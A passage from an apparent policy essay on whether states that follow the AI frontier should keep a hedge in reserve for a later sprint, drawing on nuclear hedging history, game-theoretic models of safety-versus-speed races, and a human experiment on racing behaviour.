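The government should buy this hedge only if it thinks the chance of a timely warning is above about 45 per cent. That condition is hard to meet because the first signs of acceleration would probably appear inside private companies.

False alarms reduce the value further. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where AGI isn't decisive, the government mistakenly thinks it is. Each mistaken sprint wastes 8 and gives up the 4 from diffusion, so the value of the hedge falls from 2.4 to about 1.4.

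### The parts of a hedge

A hedge needs several parts, and some take much longer to build than others. Sytsma collected the figures below for chip factories and data centres, and the other lead times are rough estimates.

| Part | Lead time | Can the state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chip production | 2.5 to 6.5 years for a factory | Hardly, but the chips have other uses |
| Power and data centres | 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre | Mostly, by serving ordinary customers |
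| Reserve of researchers | Several years | Yes, by moving them to applications |
| A laboratory at or near the frontier | Several years | Easy to close but hard to reopen |
| Intelligence on unreleased models | Possibly years | Easy to stop but hard to restart |
| Agreed signals for a sprint | Months | Yes, by changing the rules |

The table suggests starting with chips, because no other part takes as long and none of the computing capacity works without them. The cheapest parts are those that also help diffusion. A state that is already building data centres for hospitals and factories pays only for what a sprint would add, such as the fast connections that let many chips train one model. But a government can't use the same computing capacity for both at once, so hospitals will have to wait if a sprint needs the whole reserve.

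The laboratory is harder to keep in reserve. Its staff have to practise the whole process of building a model, including the steps that copying lets them skip, because leaders may stop releasing anything to copy just when a sprint begins. ByteDance's refusal to distil other companies' models is a hedge against this, whatever its founder's motive.

Signals for when to start racing cost almost nothing, but they may matter as much as the hardware. A government could decide in advance to prepare a sprint if the leaders' doubling time on an independent test fell below two months. It could respond in stages, first moving researchers and later taking computing capacity away from other users. Without an agreed rule, officials would argue about each signal as it appeared, and the people asking for money would also supply the estimates.

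Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, report that Iraqi scientists seem to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress towards a bomb than was technically possible. An AI lab director who is asked how soon a sprint could catch the leader would have similar reasons to give an optimistic estimate.

### What China has in reserve

China has put the most public money into chipmaking, the part of the capacity to race that takes longest to build. When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour its domestic chip industry, according to Brookings. This resembles an option, since Chinese companies accept less computing power now in return for a supply that Washington can't cut off later. The policy has had some success, as ByteDance has pre-trained models on Chinese chips. But Brookings expects Chinese developers to lag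 behind American ones in compute for the foreseeable future, and renting chips abroad is a poor fallback because Washington can cut off that access too.

Electricity is China's strongest reserve, although Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's supply. In an emergency, the government could divert some of that power to data centres and return it afterwards, so using this reserve would be unusually easy to reverse.

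China has a large reserve of AI researchers, but part of it is in the United States. Qian reports that researchers from China made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers there in 2025. Beijing can't count on them to return for a sprint, since few have returned so far. Chinese laboratories are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

Several Chinese laboratories are within months of the frontier, so China doesn't depend on any one of them. It is less certain what they could do without American models to learn from. Qian describes China's industry for specialised post-training data as very early-stage compared with America's, and a laboratory in a sprint would need a great deal of that data.

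The last two parts are the hardest to judge from outside. There is little public information about what Beijing knows about American companies' unreleased models. The AI Plus plan sets no conditions for a sprint, though a government might keep such conditions secret.

China therefore has the electricity, engineers and laboratories it would need to race later, but not yet the chips. If its own chip production grows enough to support frontier training, those other resources will become much more valuable.

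### Japan's nuclear hedge

Governments have more experience hedging on nuclear weapons than on AI. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03), the nuclear policy scholar Ariel Levite defined nuclear hedging as a national strategy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" to acquire the weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using the state's own technical capacity. He called Japan the most salient example.

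*Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, by Samuels and Schoff, describes a hedge with two parts. The first is an American promise to use nuclear weapons in Japan's defence, which Japanese leaders have repeatedly asked Washington to confirm. The second is the foundation for a Japanese weapons programme. Japan can enrich uranium, and extract and stockpile plutonium from used reactor fuel, all for a civilian energy industry. A 1969 Foreign Ministry study recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

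A study by the French military research institute IRSEM (2025) reports that analysts have often estimated Japan would need six months to a year to build a nuclear weapon. Samuels and Schoff write that legal, political and technical restrictions would make the attempt extremely difficult. A hedge can therefore be much weaker in practice than the equipment alone suggests.

The hedge has given Japan influence over the United States. After events such as China's first nuclear test in 1964, Japan reviewed its nuclear policy, signalled that it wanted reassurance and accepted what the United States offered. For a smaller country in AI, the equivalent of that reassurance would be a binding promise of access to an ally's best models. The ally would be more likely to keep its promise if the smaller country had some computing capacity and a competent laboratory of its own.

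It is less clear whether latent capacity also deters enemies. Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, explains that an attacker might hold back for fear that its victim would build and use a bomb during the war. But if building the bomb takes a long time, the attacker could win first or destroy the necessary facilities. Fuhrmann quotes an earlier conclusion by political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark that latency alone "provides few security benefits". Even so, Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have had latent capacity at some time, besides the ten that obtained nuclear weapons.

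Iraq shows what can happen when a state tries to use its option too late. *Seeking the Bomb*, a study of how states pursue nuclear weapons, distinguishes hedging (keeping the option to build a weapon) from sprinting (building one as fast as possible). Iraq had spent much of the 1980s building nuclear facilities, and after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it began a crash programme to get a crude weapon by April 1991. An American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait by the end of February, before that deadline. Fuhrmann thinks Iraq might not have succeeded even with a few more months.

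An AI hedge is harder to maintain than Japan's nuclear hedge because an AI reserve loses value as the leaders' models improve, while an old bomb design stays useful. If leading training runs use four times as much compute each year, a reserve big enough for a quarter of a leading run today will be enough for only a sixty-fourth of one in two years.

### When rivals see a race

Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence agencies and scholars attributed an intention to build nuclear weapons to states that had little or no desire for them. Part of the problem is that the same equipment can serve several purposes. Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capacity that a state accumulates unintentionally through civilian or other military work, and "hedging" for a deliberate choice, but a reprocessing plant looks the same in both cases.

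Even experts on Japan disagree about why it kept its nuclear capacity. IRSEM cites the historian Akira Kurosaki, who thinks the reason is partly inertia in Japan's nuclear bureaucracy. The purpose of a Chinese chip factory is at least as ambiguous, since its chips could be used in phones and hospitals, to keep open the option of racing later, or to race.

A rival's fear of a hedge can also lead it to attack. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026, when it still had no bomb. Levite and Dalton think Iranian leaders may reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them vulnerable. Japan, an American ally that accepts international inspections, has faced no such attack. How rivals respond to a hedge seems to depend on what they think of the state as well as on what it has built.

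In AI, the leader is more likely to respond by tightening chip controls or speeding up its own work. Suppose the leader mistook the hedge in the earlier example for racing, and its reaction cut the follower's chance of winning a later sprint from 15 to 8 per cent. The hedge would then be worth −0.4, so the follower would do better without it.

Openness might reduce this danger. International nuclear inspectors can measure stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and a first weapon takes roughly 8 kilograms of the former or 25 kilograms of the latter. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, but a rival can't tell from the number of chips whether they are training a frontier model or answering customers. A follower could also publish the signals that would make it sprint, which would show that it wasn't sprinting yet, but leaders would then know exactly which signals to hide.

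### The cost of being ready for a fast takeoff

A follower can prepare for a slow takeoff mostly with plans and people, but for a fast one it needs chips and finished data centres before the warning comes. Racers spend most of their money on the same things, so the follower saves only the cost of using them for training runs and experiments until it starts racing.

Suppose this preparation raises the cost of the hedge in the earlier example from 2 to 5 and cuts the cost of the later sprint from 8 to 3. Even with a timely warning, the hedge is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning the sprint is above 14 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the cheaper hedge. A fast takeoff lowers that chance because the leader gets further ahead during any given delay. If the chance is 10 per cent, the hedge is worth −1.6, slightly worse than racing from the start at the original odds.

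The objection is strongest for a state whose preparations have no other use. China would use many of the same chips and power stations for diffusion anyway, so the extra cost of its hedge might be closer to 2 than to 5. A small country that bought a reserve of chips and left it idle would pay the full price, and the chips would be out of date within a few years.

A state could instead prepare to limit its losses if a rival wins. It could keep enough chips to run copied models at scale and protect its power grid and military command systems, much as Frelinger and Mueller recommend for the United States. If spending 2 on this cut the loss from a rival's victory from 100 to 70, the net gain would be 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 4. That is more than the hedge that prepares for a sprint, and it would need no warning. The figure of 70 is a guess, and these defences might achieve very little against a truly decisive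 advantage. But they would still be useful if AGI were dangerous without being decisive, and a rival would be less likely to mistake them for racing.

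## Do follower strategies lower the risk of a race?

A follower that accepts second place might make a dangerous race less likely, because the leader would have less to fear from slowing down. But a follower that stays only a few months behind might convince the leader that it can never slow down without losing its lead. No race to AGI has yet finished, so the evidence comes from game theory and an experiment in which people played rival companies.

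### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

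A careful team can therefore lose to a less capable one. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, while a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4 and wins, with a 50% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

How far teams cut safety depends partly on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or e. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins when e is 0 and sees a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

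When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the second team limits how safe it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no higher than

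**Δ / e.**

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A rival is most dangerous when it is close behind and hates losing, but closeness alone is less of a problem. A leader only 0.2 ahead of a rival with enmity 0.2 can be completely safe, while a leader 0.5 ahead of a rival with enmity 1 takes a 50% risk of disaster.

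Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the argument also works if the teams differ. Whatever safety level the follower chooses, the leader can win with one that is Δ higher, and it prefers that to losing. So only the follower's enmity limits how safe the leader can be. Even a leader that dreads losing can be careful if it knows its follower wouldn't much mind coming second. This is the best theoretical argument that a follower's doubts about AGI make the race safer.

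But the leader has to know what its follower thinks. If officials in Washington believe that Beijing regards second place as a catastrophe, they will cut safety whether or not they are right.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the risk usually rises when there are more teams and when teams know more about capabilities. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster when capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the advantage a team could gain by giving up all its precautions.

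| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public benchmarks put the AI industry closer to the public-information case. A leader that reads that its closest rival is four months behind learns how little room it has to slow down. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

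The effect of extra teams is a reason to worry about follower strategies. Unlike a country that buys AI from others, each country that keeps its own laboratory close to the frontier adds another competitor to the race.

The model leaves out copying, which is what followers mostly do. It assumes that capabilities are fixed, so no team learns from another, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

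### What if the loser shares the gains?

Enmity depends partly on how much the loser gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If companies pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity halves. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If companies think the donations are 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, it rises only to 0.4.

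Copying can spread the gains even if the winner hasn't pledged to share them. A follower that expects to have its own version of the winner's system within months loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to take risks to win. But the winner can cut off a follower's access, whereas it couldn't back out of a binding pledge.

### When does acceleration pay?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, count the value of second place directly. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. Four quantities determine what they do:

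- A is the value of building AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting AGI after the other country has built it.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, including the risk of losing control of AGI.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline strategy beats one that accelerates, which is below one half.

If neither country accelerates, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − x, but it also brings the cost c on itself and its rival. Accelerating alone therefore pays if

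**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.**

When this is true, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. Otherwise, they are in a coordination game, in which both can be content to stay on the baseline strategy.

A valuable second place can move the countries from the first situation to the second. Suppose A is 100, x is 0.2 and c is 10. If B is 40, the left side is 18 and both countries accelerate. If B is 80 because the second country is good at diffusion, the left side is 6 and mutual restraint is stable. With these values of A, x and c, mutual restraint is stable when B is above about 67.

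Even then, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to do so. The rival has already imposed the cost c, so holding back wouldn't avoid it. In the example with B at 80, a country gains 6 by matching its rival's acceleration. However, the model leaves out the extra money that racing costs. If racing costs the follower 8 more than following, the follower will stay out of the race even when the leader accelerates. In that case, the expense of racing is a reason to follow and also makes the race less dangerous.

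The model's main limitation for this question is that its two countries are identical. A follower may value second place at 80 while the leader, which is used to dominance, values it at 40. The leader would then accelerate regardless of what the follower did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second-mover advantage would change the game, and that the United States and China may be pursuing different strategies, one focused on frontier models and the other on diffusion. If second place were worth more than first, both countries in their model would stay on the baseline strategy.

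### Does it matter when AGI arrives?

In a repeated version of RAND's model, the countries choose in each round until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI each time. In the example with B at 40, a country that accelerates alone gains a net 8 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in a given round, restraint lasts only if mutual restraint earns each country at least 8 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10 per cent, about 0.9 more is enough.

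For a government that expects AGI late, a small gain from using today's AI well can therefore be enough to justify restraint. But this holds only if restraint brings larger gains than acceleration in the meantime. If the country that accelerates also gets better commercial products, expecting AGI late favors acceleration instead.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reach a similar result by a different method, simulating developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. Some developers always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. When the prize is close, reckless developers take over unless recklessness is very likely to end in disaster for them. When the prize is far away, the safe and conditionally safe developers do better.

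If the prize is near and ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, recklessness spreads across a wide range of risk even though all developers would be better off if everyone were safe. This happens when the chance of disaster from recklessness is between 33 and 78 per cent. Doubt about AGI's arrival may therefore make followers safer while it lasts, but a breakthrough that convinced everyone that AGI was near could quickly remove that protection.

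### Could a state gain by pausing?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a race to superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each of two states either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage (not the W in the earlier threshold formula). A catastrophe is worth −C to both states. A win by a pausing state carries no risk of catastrophe, while a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk.

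Their definitions allow a simple illustration that isn't in the paper. Suppose the two states are equally capable and one of them is pausing. If the other also pauses, it has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 1 − W/2. If it races, and racing guarantees victory, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better when

**W < 0.3(1 + C).**

If C is 0, racing alone isn't worthwhile when W is below 0.3, even though it guarantees victory. Setting C to 0 takes a mild view of catastrophe, because it treats one as no worse than losing a winner-take-all race. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 1), the threshold rises to 0.6. If C is above about 2.3, racing alone is never worthwhile.

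The paper's own model favours pausing even more, because racing doesn't guarantee victory. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races against an equally matched rival that pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time, and the limit on W becomes 0.39(1 + C). At the higher level, it wins about 68 per cent of the time, and the limit becomes 0.57(1 + C).

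Pausing is harder to justify when a rival is already racing. With W at 0.3 and the lower level of uncertainty, a state would pause against an equal, racing rival only if C were above about 2. Below that, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust.

When one state is behind, the result depends heavily on how much that state thinks it would lose. Suppose the leader would win 82 per cent of the time if both states paused, and the follower would draw level if it alone raced. If W is 1, the follower races against a pausing leader unless C is above about 3.2, but the leader is willing to pause even against a racing follower once C is above about 2.6. So if C is 3, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If W is only 0.3, the follower pauses too.

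A follower that doubts AGI would be decisive could therefore be a good partner for a pause, but it could become the worst partner if it lost those doubts. This is a problem for the plan to follow now and sprint later, because the follower could cooperate for years and then change its mind when the leader most needed to slow down.

The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The 15 per cent risk from racing is estimated from surveys of AI researchers. The word "pause" is misleading, because in the model someone still wins when both states pause, so the model describes slower and more careful development better than a complete halt. It also assumes that the race ends when one state succeeds, whereas a follower would probably go on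 to build its own system.

### What people did in a race experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, who played in 172 pairs and made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more each round, 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

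Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table shows what a player could expect from simple strategies in a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe opponent | Safe against an unsafe opponent |
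|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a player did better by being safe if they could rely on their opponent to be safe too. But against an opponent who was always unsafe, a player did better by always being unsafe than by always being safe, even when the risk was 90 per cent.

Players chose Unsafe in 58 per cent of decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held up. Players at 90 per cent risk were no safer than players at 60 per cent. Both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and the difference between them was less than 0.03 standard deviations. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group at 10 per cent risk, which chose Unsafe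 64 per cent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than each of the other groups.

The result about falling behind comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers decided on after seeing their predictions fail. In their fullest analysis, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, so one more step behind would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in the version that left out first-round choices (p = 0.113).

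The effect also changed direction depending on what the player had just done. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being further ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. In a simpler analysis that ignored such combinations, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices, but the result wasn't significant at the usual level. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

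The evidence that players responded to an unsafe opponent is stronger. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player who had just been safe would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. But a different statistical method, which the researchers had planned in advance, gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed significance. They also warn that their results show associations rather than causal effects, since each choice depends on everything both players did before.

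The game is a poor test of how a follower state would behave. The players couldn't copy each other, and only a player who won or tied could suffer from unsafe development. The prize was also far larger than the 5 to 22 units players could expect to earn in the rounds, so the game resembled a race for a decisive prize. A government that doubts such a prize exists might behave quite differently.

Replacing the players with AI systems wouldn't solve this. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the same game and did not share a common strategy. Some models could recall the rules but were bad at keeping track of the race.

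### A follower that slows with the leader

None of these models includes the follower's dependence on the leader. That dependence might be the follower's biggest contribution to safety, because a follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader does.

Suppose the follower is L months behind and the leader stops for m months. The follower spends the first L months copying what the leader has already released. After that it has to rely on its own research, which moves at a fraction f of the leader's normal speed. At the end of the pause, the follower is ahead by

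**f × (m − L)**

months of ordinary progress. With a four-month lag and a 12-month pause, a follower as productive as the leader would be eight months ahead. One whose research was a quarter as productive would be two months ahead, and a pure copier would be level.

Losing two months might be acceptable in exchange for a year of safety work, especially if the follower publishes its models and the leader can copy them. The leader could lose even less time by keeping a better model private before the pause, but this might encourage the follower to become independent.

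### What a close follower adds to the danger

A follower can reduce the time the leader has for safety work even if it never takes the lead. Suppose a company wants to spend six months testing a new system before selling it. It can finish the tests and still be first to market if its rival is ten months behind, but it may cut the tests in half if the rival is only three months behind. Copying allows the leader to pause for longer without being overtaken by much, but it also makes the leader more likely to lose its place as first to market during routine testing.

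The follower is also another developer that could cause an accident. If the leader's system has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and the follower's later copy has an 85 per cent chance, the chance that both avoid disaster is about 81 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. The follower might lower its own risk by learning from the leader's mistakes, but it may also copy a model's abilities without repeating the original developer's tests.

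Open-weight release makes this worse because nobody can recall a published model, even one as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. A state that doubts AGI will be decisive may compete with restraint at the frontier and still spread dangerous tools, because that doubt doesn't make it careful about misuse.

Copying could also spread safety methods. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, making safety precautions slow teams down less has the same effect as making capability more important, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. For two teams with enmity 1 and public capabilities, doubling the range of capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 42 per cent, and doubling it again lowers the chance to 23 per cent. A leader that published its safety methods while protecting its strongest models might get some of this benefit without giving up much of its lead.

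### Which effect is stronger?

Whether a follower makes the race safer depends mostly on what it thinks it would lose by coming second and on how far it can advance alone.

| | It would lose little by coming second | It would lose a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| **It depends on the leader** | The leader can slow down with little to fear | The leader can slow down for a while, but the follower has reason to seek independence or attempt sabotage |
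| **It can advance alone** | The follower may overtake a paused leader, but has little reason to cut safety to do it | Both sides have reason to cut safety, most of all when the lead is short |

China probably belongs between the two rows, since its laboratories distil American models but also do original research. Its column is harder to determine. The AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI, which suggests that Beijing doesn't see a decisive race, but a government that does see one could act the same way for now because of scarcity.

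The leader's own policies can move a follower from one part of the table to another. Chip controls and limits on distillation lengthen the lead, which by itself allows more safety. They may also persuade the follower that coming second would be disastrous, and give it a reason to stop depending on the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if a leader increased its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised its follower's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. If enmity rose only to 0.5, its safety level would rise to 0.6.
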